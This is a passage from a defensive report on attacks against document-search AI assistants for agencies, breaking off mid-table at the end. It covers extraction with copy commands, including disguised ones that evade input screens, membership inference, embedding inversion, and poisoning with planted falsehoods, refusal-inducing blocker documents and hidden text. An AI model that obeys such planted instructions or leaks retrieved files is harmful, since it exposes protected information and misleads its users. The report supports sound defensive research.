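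In the same study, researchers attacked 25 GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT to which people can attach their own files. All 25 leaked text within two queries. With 100 queries, the researchers recovered 41% of a 77,000-word book (roughly 32,000 words) and 3% of a 1,569,000-word collection (roughly 47,000 words). The attack did about as well on both, and the percentage was lower for the collection mainly because it was larger. Later experiments show the same effect.

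RAG-Thief, by Jiang and colleagues, made the attack adaptive. The attacker's own language model reads each stolen chunk, writes text that could continue it, and uses that text as the next anchor. Other attacks search by keyword or steer away from regions they have already explored. The newest attack, in *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026), needs no language model on the attacker's side. It replaces words in a stolen chunk until an embedding model on the attacker's computer places the result far from everything already seen, then sends the result as the next anchor.

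In tests on five systems with 1,000 documents each, SNAPRAG recovered half of each collection in 208 to 997 queries. With its full budget of 1,000 or 2,000 queries, it recovered 68.5% to 96.9%. The systems all ran on small open models, and 1,000 documents is a small collection, perhaps the size of one team's case files.

### LeakDojo

These studies used different models, collections and query budgets, which made their attacks hard to compare. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) ran six attacks under the same conditions on four public collections: 3,633 medical documents, 5,183 scientific documents, 57,638 financial documents and 577,401 emails from the energy company Enron. It used six main models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and tested eight more on the medical documents.

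Each attack had 200 queries, and each search returned five documents, so an attack could fetch at most 1,000. The main measure is the share of that maximum that leaked. A document counted as leaked if its ROUGE-L overlap with the answer exceeded 0.5. The highest score was 88.3%, for the Pirates of the RAG attack on the Enron emails with Gemini 3 Flash. That is about 880 emails, or 0.15% of the collection.

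The ranking of the attacks depended heavily on the model. On the same emails, Pirates of the RAG leaked 83.2% of the maximum with GPT-5.1 and 6.8% with DeepSeek-V3, while RAG-Thief leaked 3.3% with GPT-5.1 and 64.4% with DeepSeek-V3. If one attack fails against an agency's system, others may still succeed.

Zhang and colleagues found that a simple product explains most of the variation:

leakage ≈ (share of the maximum that the searches reached) × (share of queries on which the command worked)

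Leakage in Zeng's random-text attack depended on both retrieval and copying. On the Enron emails, its searches reached about 87% of the maximum with Gemini 3 Flash and 86% with DeepSeek-V3, but the copy command worked on 88.5% of queries with Gemini and 0.2% with DeepSeek. Leakage was 72.3% with Gemini and 0.1% with DeepSeek. Training a model to refuse makes copying less likely, but a permission check before the search prevents it from retrieving any forbidden document.

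Models that scored higher on a standard test of instruction-following tended to leak more (r = 0.578, a moderate correlation). The type of command also matters, since DeepSeek-V3 resisted some commands. Stronger models have appeared since, but the trend gives agencies no reason to expect that upgrading will stop the leakage.

The researchers also added three common components to the basic system. A reranker made almost no difference. A query rewriter, which turns one question into several versions before the search, raised coverage of the medical documents from about 52% to 69% in the component tests but lowered coverage of the scientific documents by a few points. These results are more mixed than the researchers' summary suggests, which reports that the rewriter raises coverage and helps badly chosen anchors most.

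A summariser, which extracts the relevant parts of the retrieved text before the main model sees them, cut leakage sharply in most cases. With the model Gemma 3 27B, it reduced leakage on the scientific documents from 20.2% to 0.9%, but it also reduced faithfulness, a score for how closely the answers follow the retrieved text, from 86.4 to 41.4. An officer who needs the exact hotel rate would probably not accept that trade-off. The trade-off was better on the financial documents, where leakage fell from 39.2% to 8.5% and faithfulness from 89.6 to 78.5.

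The researchers tested the defences using DeepSeek-V3 and the financial documents. A second model screened each query for signs of theft and removed suspicious instructions. An output filter then blocked answers that overlapped too closely with the retrieved text. The researchers also wrote new commands that present the copying as a routine text-processing job. The figures below are for one of those commands and are given as percentages of the maximum.

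| Source of the anchors | Original command, no defence | Original command, input screen | Disguised command, input screen | Disguised command, input screen and output filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random web text | 7.3 | 0.6 | 59.0 | 25.9 |
| Questions written by a model | 57.5 | 0.2 | 59.6 | 26.5 |
| Pirates of the RAG | 48.7 | 0.2 | 57.9 | 26.9 |
| RAG-Thief | 30.3 | 2.0 | 23.1 | 9.0 |

The screen looks nearly perfect against the original commands but did little against the disguised one. In three of the four rows, the disguised command extracted more from the screened system than the original command did from an unprotected one. The output filter roughly halved the leakage, but an attacker with 200 queries still obtained about 260 documents. The experiment used one model and one collection, but it supports Anderson's warning that failed break-ins don't prove a system secure.

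Ready-made guard models did no better against disguised commands. Prompt Guard 2, which looks for injections, cut Pirates of the RAG from 48.7% to 12.4%, but 52.1% got through when the researchers switched to their other disguised command. Llama Guard 3, a general content moderator, didn't reduce the original attack. That helps explain why Coşğun and colleagues still recovered 50.7% to 96.3% of the documents after putting Llama Guard in front of their five systems. Their test shows that content moderation is a poor defence against extraction, but it is weaker evidence about defences built for the purpose.

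Two hundred queries is also a small number, which Zhang and colleagues chose partly because an operator might notice a longer attack. In an extended run, Pirates of the RAG covered 47.0% of a collection after 1,000 queries and 83.7% after 6,000, with the last thousand adding only 1.5 percentage points. An attacker who can wait can therefore extract most of a small collection, though the final part takes many more queries.

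### The February 2026 benchmark

A few months before LeakDojo, a separate team compared six attacks in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026). They tested the attacks on about 112,000 medical conversations, 517,000 Enron emails, 26,000 Harry Potter records and 1,300 Pokémon entries. They used three embedding models and four language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and small versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5). These language models are now well behind the best available. In the cost comparison, each attack had 200 queries.

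The researchers measured the search and answer stages of an attack separately. They scored the search by dividing the number of distinct target documents retrieved by the total number of documents retrieved, so repeats lowered the score. They scored the answer by how closely it matched the retrieved text, once in wording and once in meaning. They also recorded how often a query produced an informative answer drawn from the collection.

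An attack called DGEA searched most effectively, averaging 60.9% across the four collections. It finds the region of the embedding space farthest from everything it has already extracted, then builds a string of words whose embedding falls there. The string isn't natural language, and the method worked well only if the attacker used the same embedding model as the target. That requirement gives agencies little protection, because many systems use one of a few public embedding models and an attacker can try each in turn. Attacks that used natural sentences worked about equally well with any of the embedding models.

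The researchers then improved all six attacks with a small change that made each new query differ from the earlier queries as well as from the stolen text. For an attack that targeted randomly sampled embeddings, the result rose from 56.9% to 71.8%.

They tested four main defences:

- a model that rejects suspicious queries before the search
- a minimum similarity score for retrieved documents
- a system prompt that forbids revealing private text
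- an instruction to summarise the documents instead of quoting them.

Query screening blocked most attacks that contained a copy command, but it had almost no effect on IKEA, an attack made up of ordinary questions. Requiring a minimum similarity score cut DGEA's search result from 60.9% to 24.0%, because its odd strings don't closely match any document. IKEA's result rose from 24.5% to 31.3%, presumably because the threshold discarded weak matches that were mostly repeats. Raising the threshold to 0.5 or above stopped nearly every attack, but also kept the system from finding many documents that legitimate users needed.

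The summarising instruction reduced copying in every attack, but by very different amounts. In one simple attack on a Vietnamese medical collection, the wording score fell from 100 to 4. On a Chinese collection, it fell only from 61 to 36. An agency that works in several languages would need to test the instruction in each one.

How the agency stores its text also affects how much leaks. Fixed-length chunks leaked less than whole emails or conversations, because they break up the narrative and their overlapping edges waste the attacker's queries on repeated text. This agrees with the 2024 finding that models copy long, coherent chunks more readily. Storing documents as short statements of fact that each relate two things leaked the most sensitive information per word.

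SAGE, another defence described in an appendix, rewrites the whole collection in advance so that the system searches only the rewritten version. It did better than the summarising instruction, but Qi, Sahu and colleagues tested it only on the two smaller collections because of the expense. They estimated that processing the Enron emails would cost about $6,100 and take more than ten days. A large agency could afford that. The bigger problems are that its officers often need the exact words of a regulation or a witness statement, and that the rewritten text would still carry much of the original meaning.

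### Ordinary questions

The IKEA attack starts with a list of topics likely to appear in the collection and sends the system natural questions about them. It drops topics that bring refusals or irrelevant answers and moves on to topics related to those that succeed. A person reading the log might mistake the questions for an employee's ordinary queries.

The attack copied almost no text as measured by ROUGE-L, scoring 0.2 on the Chinese medical collection and 2.0 on the Vietnamese one. However, ROUGE-L measures copied wording, and an agency mostly cares about facts. If Ames learns from a paraphrase which pier has no night guard, the pier security survey has leaked even if the ROUGE-L score is low.

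Another quiet attack, RAGCrawler, maps the facts it has extracted and sends queries to fill the gaps. Coşğun and colleagues allowed it 1,000 queries against each of their five systems. It reproduced at most 1.0% of the documents word for word, but the systems retrieved 38.4% to 84.1% of them for useful answers to its queries. The larger figures overstate the loss somewhat, because they count a retrieved document even if the answer used only one line of it or none.

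Filters can detect little in this attack because both the questions and the answers look like normal use of the assistant. An agency can limit the number of questions or check long query histories for an unusually wide range of topics, but these measures will also affect some honest researchers. LeakDojo's results for IKEA don't establish how much the attack extracts without a copy command, because Zhang and colleagues added one to compare it with the other attacks.

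A system can also leak information through the questions it asks. *Sensitivity-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Intent Clarification* (Larooij, 2026) considers an assistant that helps members of the public narrow down freedom-of-information requests. To ask useful questions, the assistant has to search the files, including some that may be withheld from the requester. If someone asks for records about a port and the assistant replies "Do you mean the 2024 corruption inquiry?", it has revealed that the inquiry exists without quoting any document. Larooij proposes using vaguer descriptions that fit several documents equally well, or adding random noise to the search results, but reports no experiments.

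### Finding out whether a file exists

In membership inference, the attacker tries to learn whether the collection contains a particular document. Mu and colleagues describe the basic method, in which the attacker turns the suspected document into a query and checks whether the answer matches the document unusually well. Larooij lists three variations from earlier research. An attacker can ask outright whether the text is there, remove some words and ask the system to fill them in, or ask questions so specific that only that document could answer them. The published attacks need few questions, as the title of *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) indicates. *E-MIA* (2026) notes that the attacker can infer membership even if the system never discloses any text verbatim.

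Similar documents can lead an attacker to conclude wrongly that a particular document is in the collection. If an agency holds nine near-identical drafts of a contract but not the tenth, an answer that matches the tenth may come from any of the nine. *DCMI* (2025) addresses this by altering the query slightly, which weakens the match much more when the exact document is in the collection than when the system has found only a similar one. Agencies keep many drafts and standard forms, so attackers probably get more false matches from an agency's collection than from a typical test collection.

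For a private company, the harm is usually to a person or a business relationship. *Five Queries Are Enough* gives as examples a patient's record, a contract and an internal compliance document, any of which can reveal something just by being in the knowledge base. For an intelligence or police agency, the existence of a file may itself be secret. A ship's captain who learns that there is a file on them knows that somebody is watching, and a payment record among the informant reports may identify an informant before anyone reads the amount. Executive Order 13526 therefore allows an agency to refuse to confirm or deny that requested records exist when their existence is itself classified.

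A document assistant undoes an agency's refusal to confirm that a file exists if it replies "I can't share that file" or counts withheld results. The safe reply is the one it would give if the file had never existed, and the surest way to produce that reply is to exclude the file from that user's search. The attacker must still have the document already or know enough about it to ask. The attack is most useful to somebody who has a leaked paper and wants to know whether it is genuine.

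### Recovering text from stolen embeddings

The attacks described so far extract text through the assistant, while embedding inversion reconstructs it from a stolen copy of the embeddings, the numbers stored in the index. The best-known method, vec2text, trains one model to guess the text behind an embedding and a second to correct the guess. It then embeds each corrected guess, compares the result with the stolen embedding and corrects the guess again. In its strongest published result, from 2023, it recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly.

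In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) extended the method to commercial embedding models from OpenAI and Mistral, and also tested an older open model. They used 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories and allowed up to five corrections.

| Embedding model | Health questions recovered exactly | General instructions recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
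| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base (open) | 14.8% | 11.1% |

The health questions may have been easier because so many use the same phrases. Many of the inexact results were close in meaning to the original text, but the researchers did not separately check whether names and numbers were recovered correctly, and those are often what an agency most needs to protect. A typical chunk is also several times longer than 80 characters. The test shows that an attacker can recover short texts word for word from their embeddings, but it does not show how much of a full page an attacker would recover.

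The attacker needs the embeddings and access to the model that made them. For a commercial service, an ordinary account provides that access. Training the two models for OpenAI's embeddings took about two and a half days on five graphics cards. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) dismisses one proposed protection, multiplying every embedding by a secret number, because dividing each embedding by its length removes the multiplier. Adding random noise obscures the text but also disturbs the meaning that the search relies on.

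A thief who copies an index containing both embeddings and text chunks can read the text without inverting the embeddings. Inversion matters when an agency stores them separately, for instance by keeping Secret text on its own servers and sending only embeddings to an outside search service. In that case, the agency should give the embeddings the same security label as the text.

### What a single pool leaves out

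The extraction experiments treat all documents as equally secret and all users as equally unauthorised. In *SoK*, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in retrieval-augmented generation systems and found that few explain exactly what kind of leakage they are protecting against. An agency has to ask whether the person extracting the text was allowed to read it, which the experiments don't address.

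In the ports agency, pre-filtering with correct permissions limits Ames to the travel manual, the grievance file and the inspection timetable, however good the attack is. Repeating the travel manual word for word is then a legitimate use of the assistant, and a filter that blocks it gets in Ames's way.

If the index also returns the smuggling assessment for Ames's query, every figure in these studies becomes relevant, because only the model can then keep Ames from seeing a Secret document. LeakDojo shows how much that protection depends on the wording of a command. Even a leakage rate of 1%, which may be acceptable for a shop's product catalogue, is dangerous here because one leaked informant report can get somebody killed. None of these experiments tested a system with permissions.

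Extraction can still do harm when the user is authorised to read the documents, because it lets the user copy many of them quickly. Cole is allowed to read any informant report, but opening them one at a time takes weeks and leaves a record in the file store. An automated attack could copy them much faster, and if the agency logs opened files but not retrieved chunks, the file store would show nothing unusual. The potential harm is greater because the ACL admits Cole to the whole folder, while Cole may have a need to know for only a dozen of the reports. Limits on each user's queries, and alerts on the number of different documents retrieved, address this problem better than a filter on the wording of answers.

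Agencies deliberately keep their restricted categories small, which also makes it easier for an attacker to extract a large share of the most sensitive material. An attacker with 200 queries can extract very little of a collection of half a million emails. If LANTERN grew to 1,000 reports, it would be as large as each collection in the SNAPRAG tests, where a few hundred queries were often enough to extract half the documents.

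## Experiments on corrupting what the system retrieves

In a poisoning experiment, the attacker writes a document and somebody else asks the question. Unlike the attacker in the extraction experiments, who asked the questions and read the answers, this attacker needs no account on the system and may never see the reply.

### The two conditions

To work, a planted text has to come up in the search and then change the model's answer. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition, and point out that meeting one can make the other harder to meet. A text that only repeats the question will almost certainly come up in the search but gives the model no answer to copy, while a convincing falsehood may be worded too differently from the question for the search to find it.

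PoisonedRAG therefore joins two pieces:

planted text = S + I

The part of the poisoned text labelled I is a passage of about 30 words that presents the false answer as fact. The attacker has a language model write it, checks that a model given only this passage as context produces the false answer, and asks for another version if it doesn't. This took between one and three attempts on average. The other part, S, makes the system more likely to retrieve the text, and an attacker who knows nothing about the embedding model can use the question itself as S.

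The researchers planted five texts for each of 100 questions. In the main test, the system searched 2.7 million Wikipedia passages and gave the five best matches to PaLM 2, a Google model of the time. They also tested each piece alone, and a planted instruction telling the model which answer to give.

| Planted text | Share of retrieved passages that were planted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
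| Question only | 100% | 3% |
| Falsehood only | 48% | 69% |
| Instruction | 73% | 62% |
| Question and falsehood | 96% | 97% |

Across three collections and eight models, the combined text succeeded 88% to 99% of the time, the source of the often-repeated figure of about 90% success with five planted texts. As the middle column shows, almost everything the model read was false, because the attacker planted as many texts as the system retrieved. The result is good evidence that a model will repeat a context written entirely by an attacker, but weaker evidence about how it handles one forged memo among four genuine ones.

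### Falsehoods, instructions and refusals

A planted instruction is easier for a detector to spot than a planted falsehood and worked less often in this test. But it can also make an assistant with tools send email or fetch files.

In a jamming attack, the attacker tries to make the assistant decline a question, rather than answer it falsely or take an action. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) did this with a single "blocker" document, which led the model to reply that it lacked information or that answering would be unsafe. A contractor with a poor safety record might well prefer a refusal to a false answer, which staff could check against the files. Assistants decline questions so often that few people investigate when it happens.

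The simplest blocker contains an instruction to ignore everything else. The researchers also built one without any instruction, starting from 50 meaningless tokens. Their program replaced one token at a time, asked the system the target question after each change, and kept whichever version brought the answer closest to a refusal. With 32 candidates in each of up to 1,000 rounds, the program could need to edit the document and ask the question 32,000 times. An insider with automated access might manage this if nobody watches the logs, but an outsider who mails in a letter can't and would have to use the instruction. Models with higher scores on standard safety tests were more vulnerable, presumably because the attack exploits their readiness to refuse.

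### What happens when the true answer is there too

In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran 13 attacks under the same conditions, with GPT-4o mini answering from five passages. PoisonedRAG reached 62% on the Wikipedia questions, well below its original score. They attribute the gap mostly to the change of model.

They then added more passages containing the correct answers, in two stages. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell to 11% and then to 3%. The success rate of jamming fell from between 59% and 87%, depending on the method, to 4% or less. In the original collection, the search usually found only one correct passage per question, which left four of the top five places for the attacker. With more correct passages, the planted ones either missed the top five or appeared alongside passages that contradicted them.

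Repetition across documents protects some of an agency's facts better than others. The hotel rate probably appears in the travel manual, a dozen memos and a page of frequently asked questions, but the name of the pier where an informant expects a delivery may appear in only one report. Facts like the pier's name are more sensitive and easier for an attacker to falsify.

The strongest attack on the enlarged collections was a version of CorruptRAG, which still succeeded 50% and then 20% of the time. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG for an attacker who can plant only one text per question. The basic method is to describe the correct answer as outdated and the false one as the update, so that genuine passages seem to support the attacker's account.

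In a further comparison of ten models, all were vulnerable, although Claude was much more resistant than the others. Using a more resistant model can evidently help, but an agency has to test the one it uses.

### Rerankers and single documents

Many working systems have a reranker, but earlier attacks were designed without considering one. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained small rerankers on harmless examples and gave every attack five documents. With one of these rerankers, the basic CorruptRAG attack fell from 85.8% to 3.0% and PoisonedRAG from 72.6% to 34.8%. An embedding model processes the question and the passage separately, while a reranker processes them together and can lower the score of a passage with a question awkwardly pasted onto the front. The researchers also attached the target question to every candidate passage before reranking,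 which cancelled the advantage of copying it. An agency that installs a standard reranker without this step may get less protection.

They then designed an attack for systems with a reranker. A language model writes a passage that opens with the false answer, uses the confident tone of an encyclopedia, and stays on the subject. A program then changes about five characters, roughly 1% of the text, where doing so most improves the score the reranker gives the passage. Five such documents succeeded on 72.2% of the Wikipedia questions, and one alone succeeded on 58.6%. On a collection of web pages, one document succeeded on 31.6%. An attacker needs a copy of a reranker to make the character changes, but five documents without them still reached 63.0%.

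These tests used open models with seven to nine billion parameters, far smaller than those an agency would probably buy today. The single-document figures are still the most relevant to the risk from an outsider who submits one file.

An agency that leaves superseded guidance in its index can corrupt its system's answers without any attacker. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested what happens when the search returns a document that was once correct. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions in each field correctly without documents. Outdated documents misled it on 74 of 83 medical questions, 12 of 46 legal questions and 2 of 15 policy questions, though the policy sample is too small to show that the risk there is low. For an older model, GPT-4o, ranking newer documents higher reduced the error rate from 62.1% to 52.9% in one medical test and made no real difference in another.

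### Text that human readers do not see

A clerk who reads a submission before filing it may notice a strange claim, but not if the claim is hidden. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a compliance report in a Word file. The file contains a claim, formatted as hidden text, that the supplier has a security certification it doesn't have, and a claim in the description attached to a drawing that the supplier is already approved. Neither appears in Word's normal view, but two common extraction tools pass the hidden text to the model as ordinary text. Some extractors also skip footers, footnotes and text boxes, so a warning that the clerk can see may never reach the model.

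PDF files allow the same mismatch, because the page on screen can differ from the text a program extracts. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) tested ordinary requests for a summary or a short answer on files that had this mismatch but contained no instructions to the model. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes related work on altered fonts, in which the letters a reader sees are not the letters a program extracts. Hidden text can also carry instructions, as it did in one court filing.

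*Beyond the Editing Canvas* (2026) finds that deleting invisible text, a natural first defence, misses most of the mechanisms in Office files. A spreadsheet cell, for instance, can display one value and store another, with nothing hidden in the usual sense. In a sample of about 4,260 ordinary files, sixteen of the telltale constructions were rare enough to flag for a person to check. Five others, including hidden columns and image descriptions, each appeared in 2.75% to 16.5% of files of the relevant type, so an agency that rejected every file containing them would turn away many legitimate documents. PhantomLint, a detector described in *CrackedPDFs*, takes the more general approach of comparing the extracted text with the page as displayed.

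### A changed number in a tax document

The experiment closest to government work is in *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026), which uses 2,742 passages from US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) documents. Patil generated 430 attacks from these passages by altering figures in them, as an insider with editing rights might.

Such an edit is hard to detect from embeddings, which mainly reflect a text's subject. A passage about the standard deduction, the amount most taxpayers can subtract from their income, has nearly the same embedding whether it gives the figure as $15,000 or $65,000. Patil puts the mean "sensitivity gap" between figures and embeddings at a factor of 1,459. Defences that look for passages with unusual embeddings therefore missed 82% of the attacks on the IRS passages.

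RAGShield compares the figures themselves. For example, several genuine passages might give the deduction for a single person as $15,000, while an insider has changed one copy to $15,500.

1. When documents enter the knowledge base, the software extracts each figure and uses the nearby text to work out what it measures. It records "standard deduction, single: $15,000" in a registry, along with the source.
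2. When a taxpayer asks about the deduction, the search returns the altered passage, and the software extracts $15,500 from it.
3. It looks up the same item in the registry, finds that the other sources give $15,000, and marks the passage as disputed.
4. It replaces the passage with one from the most trusted source that contains the agreed figure. The model reads $15,000.

A calendar of expected updates accounts for legitimate changes. The IRS announces new amounts in October or November, so a new figure is expected then, but a person reviews one that appears in March. Without the calendar, cross-checking would wrongly favor last year's figure every autumn, when the most sources still support it.

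None of the 430 attacks succeeded, with a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 1% for the success rate. In a separate test of eight questions, TinyLlama, a small model, answered none correctly from the altered passages and seven correctly with RAGShield. The remaining question, about a Medicare premium, failed because the software did not match $185 with $185.00.

The perfect score deserves caution because Patil, the sole author, generated the attacks himself, rebuilt the competing defences from their published descriptions, and wrote the extraction patterns for government figures of this kind. When he simulated an attacker who knew how the defence worked, 43 of 139 attempts (30.9%) succeeded. That average understates the risk. Writing the number in words, abbreviating it to "$15.5K", or expressing it as a percentage of last year's amount worked every time, and an attacker who knew this would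 use only those methods.

Cross-checking also requires other sources to compare, and Patil assumes that most of them are correct. He tested a registry with three sources for each item. The software detected 83.3% of false figures when all three sources were correct, 87.5% when two were false, and 45.8% when all three were false. The 87.5% rate overstates the protection, because the software can detect a disagreement whichever side is wrong. When two of the three sources are false, the "agreed" figure that replaces the disputed passage may be false.

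The first version of the paper described a different system under the same name, which relied on signed documents and embedding checks. Patil tested it on 500 Wikipedia passages with 63 planted documents. The paper reported a success rate of zero for its five main kinds of attacker, but only 8% to 13% of questions had gone wrong without any defence. The later version's central finding contradicts the first version's claim that its embedding checks caught the change from $15,000 to $15,500.

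In the first version, Patil replaced 20 existing passages with copies in which one number had changed, and 17.5% of the questions then received wrong answers. The embeddings of the altered copies had an average similarity of 0.9964 to those of the originals. The checks ran only on newly added documents, so they did not cover these edits. They would probably have missed them anyway, because the contradiction check flagged similarities between 0.55 and 0.92 and would have treated a closer match as a duplicate.

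### Which defence stops which attacker

A provenance check establishes where a document came from and whether anyone has changed it since, usually with a digital signature. Voting produces a separate answer from each retrieved passage, then combines the answers. Outlier removal discards passages that look unlike the rest or read unnaturally. Claim checking compares specific statements across sources, as RAGShield does with figures.

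| Defence | Outsider who submits a document | Attacker who uses email | Insider who can edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance check | Stops forged official documents | Stops mail posing as an official source | Does not stop a validly signed falsehood |
| Voting | Works if most retrieved passages are true | Same, but a sender can flood the index | Same, unless the insider edits several sources |
| Outlier removal | Catches clumsy text | Catches clumsy text | Rarely works |
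| Claim checking | Catches a wrong figure that other sources contradict | Same | Same, unless the insider edits the other sources |

The table leaves out users without the right clearance because they have no permission to write to the index and so cannot plant anything in it. They could do so if the assistant saved conversations or users' corrections to the shared index, because any question could then add text to it.

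In Patil's first version, signatures alone stopped every unsigned or forged document but didn't help against insiders with valid signatures, where 8.0% of questions went wrong with or without the check. Patil also offers a proof that the success rate of outside attackers falls in proportion to the share of signed documents, so that signing 90% of the collection would remove 90% of the risk. That doesn't follow if the system still admits unsigned files, since PoisonedRAG needed only five texts among millions. The guarantee is convincing when the system admits only signed documents, but few agencies could work that way because most of their existing documents are unsigned.

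Voting has been less reliable. In the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, a voting system called RobustRAG cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 31%. Against the newer attack by Yang and colleagues, it cut the rate only from 72.2% to 69.2%, and answering 100 questions took 25 minutes instead of about three and a half. If most of the retrieved passages are the attacker's, the attacker's answer wins the vote.

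How well outlier removal works depends heavily on the method. Filters based on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, hardly affected PoisonedRAG in the benchmark. In the same benchmark, TrustRAG, which groups similar passages to find suspicious ones, cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 5%. It cut the newer attack's success rate only from 72.2% to 48.0%. Xu and colleagues see this as part of a wider pattern in which attackers write fluent text that fits the collection, while many filters are still designed to catch text that looks abnormal. They add that researchers seldom test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works. Filters can also discard honest passages, such as the one dissenting inspection report in an agency's files, and *GuardRAG* (2026) measures this loss separately.

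Of the four defenses, only claim checking has shown good results against a number changed by an insider, and so far only for figures in tax documents. A false route in the smuggling assessment may be harder to catch, because it has no dollar sign for pattern matching to detect and there may be no second source to check it against.

### Who may write, relabel and approve

Document permissions hardly help against poisoning, because the reader is allowed to see the false document. If a clerk files a shipping company's false "correction" beside the inspection timetable, Ames, Brandt and Cole all have permission to read it, and the assistant may give them the wrong date.

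The permissions that matter here control who can change the collection. The company's letter should go into a separate store for outside submissions, and only the person responsible for the timetable should be able to move its contents into the official version. The assistant can still search the submissions when Ames asks what the company wrote, but it should not use them to tell Ames when the next inspection is.

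Patil's first version offers a softer form of this separation, in which the ranking takes account of the source:

score = similarity × trust

Each document's score is its similarity to the question multiplied by the trust value of its source, which is 0.8 for agency publications and 0.3 for public comments. A public comment letter worded to match the question might have a similarity of 0.95 and score 0.285, while the genuine timetable, with a similarity of 0.60, scores 0.48 and ranks first. If somebody relabels the letter as an agency publication, its score rises to 0.76 and it ranks above the timetable. Agencies therefore need to control who can change source labels as strictly as who can edit the text. Protecting only the classification labels does not prevent this attack.

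Approved documents also need protection from later edits. After his system failed to notice the replaced passages, Patil proposed storing a hash of each document, a short code computed from its exact contents. Changing even one digit produces a different hash, so the software can detect small edits that an embedding misses and keep the new version out of the index until somebody approves it. Brandt is allowed to edit the smuggling assessment, so a second analyst should approve any changes to it. That analyst might still miss a false route, but Brandt could no longer change Cole's answers alone.

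Email is the hardest source to control in this way because nobody approves a message before it arrives. An agency can leave mailboxes out of the index used to answer factual questions, or have the assistant search an officer's mail only when explicitly asked to. Either choice makes the assistant somewhat less convenient, and an officer who asks for the latest inspection date may miss a genuine change that a colleague emailed that morning.

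## Experiments on input sanitisation and output filtering

An agency that lets its assistant read email, tenders or public comments needs a way to handle text that nobody has approved. Input sanitisation means checking, cleaning or rejecting text before the model reads it, and output filtering means checking the model's answer. Both arguably matter more when an agency runs its own retrieval than when a supplier runs it.

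### What control of retrieval adds

The argument is that the agency has more information about the retrieved text than the model's supplier does. Suppose Ames asks when the next inspection is, and the search returns one chunk from the official timetable and another from a shipping company's letter. A company that only supplies the model receives two paragraphs about inspections. The agency also knows that an outsider wrote one of them, what label each carries, what Ames may read, and whether Ames's screen will load images, so its software can check the letter strictly and leave the timetable alone.

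An agency that runs the retrieval itself can also check each document once, at ingestion, when there is time for a slow check and for a person to review doubtful cases. A filter that runs only when someone asks a question has perhaps a second to work, and it rechecks the same clean chunks repeatedly. If it wrongly flags 1% of clean chunks and each question retrieves five, about 5% of ordinary questions will trigger it (1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%). After the model answers, the agency's software still holds the retrieved chunks and can compare the answer with them.

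An agency does not make a filter more accurate by running it on its own servers, because a classifier that misses an injection on a supplier's servers will miss it on the agency's too. An agency that builds its own pipeline also takes on work that a supplier would otherwise do, such as updating the detector when attacks change. A large supplier may well do that work better because it sees attacks on many customers. The value of control therefore depends on how well a measure works and whether it uses information that only the agency has.

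### Cleaning, marking and detecting

Stripping hidden text requires the original file. Most formatting is lost by the time a chunk reaches the model, so text hidden by formatting, such as white letters on a white page, can no longer be distinguished from visible text. A detector such as PhantomLint therefore has to run at ingestion. Even a perfect hidden-text detector would not stop instructions written in visible text.

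Spotlighting marks untrusted passages so that the model can distinguish them from its instructions. In one version, the software puts delimiters with a random ending around the passage, replaces every space in the passage with a short random string, and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. An outsider can't predict the random parts and so can't easily imitate the end of the passage. The marking is reliable, but the model may still follow an instruction in the marked text.

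Detectors are meant to recognise injections and reject the text that contains them. One kind is a text classifier, a model trained on examples of attacks and harmless writing. Another is an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to look for injections. A third, TaskTracker, records a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, before and after it reads the outside text. A simple statistical test on the difference indicates whether the model has drifted from its task. TaskTracker needs access to the activations, but an agency can run it on a small open model placed in front of whichever model writes the answers.

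Developers can also train the answering model to ignore embedded instructions. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy trains a model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above any in a document. Meta SecAlign trains a model on pairs of responses to prefer the one that ignores a planted instruction over the one that obeys it.

Xu and colleagues point out that such detection and training act only after retrieved text reaches the model and prevent neither poisoning nor the extraction of private documents.

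### The LLMail-Inject contest

In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) tested most of these measures against people who knew about them. They built a simulated email assistant and offered prizes to anyone whose email made it send an unauthorised message. Over two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts.

In the simplest task, the user asked for a summary of two emails, one of them the attacker's. In the task closest to what an agency faces, the user asked about a budget, the search returned the ten most relevant emails, and the attacker had to make the assistant find a profit forecast in another email and send it out. Participants never saw the assistant's reply, but they learned after each attempt which stages had worked, and failed attempts carried no penalty.

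Most attempts failed. In the first phase, the assistant received about 362,000 of the attackers' 371,000 emails. About 180,000 of these escaped detection, but only about 3,000 of those made the assistant send the intended content to the intended address. Of the emails that the defences flagged, about 21,400 would have done the same. Attackers evidently found it hard to write an email that was both inconspicuous and effective.

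Each detector's detection rate below covers only emails that made the assistant call its email tool. The number of tries is an average over the teams that eventually succeeded. The last column shows the share of teams that stole the profit forecast when GPT-4o mini was the answering model.

| Defence | Detected, phase 1 | Detected, phase 2 | Tries before first success | Teams that stole the forecast |
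|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.4% | 42.5% | 89 | 60.0% |
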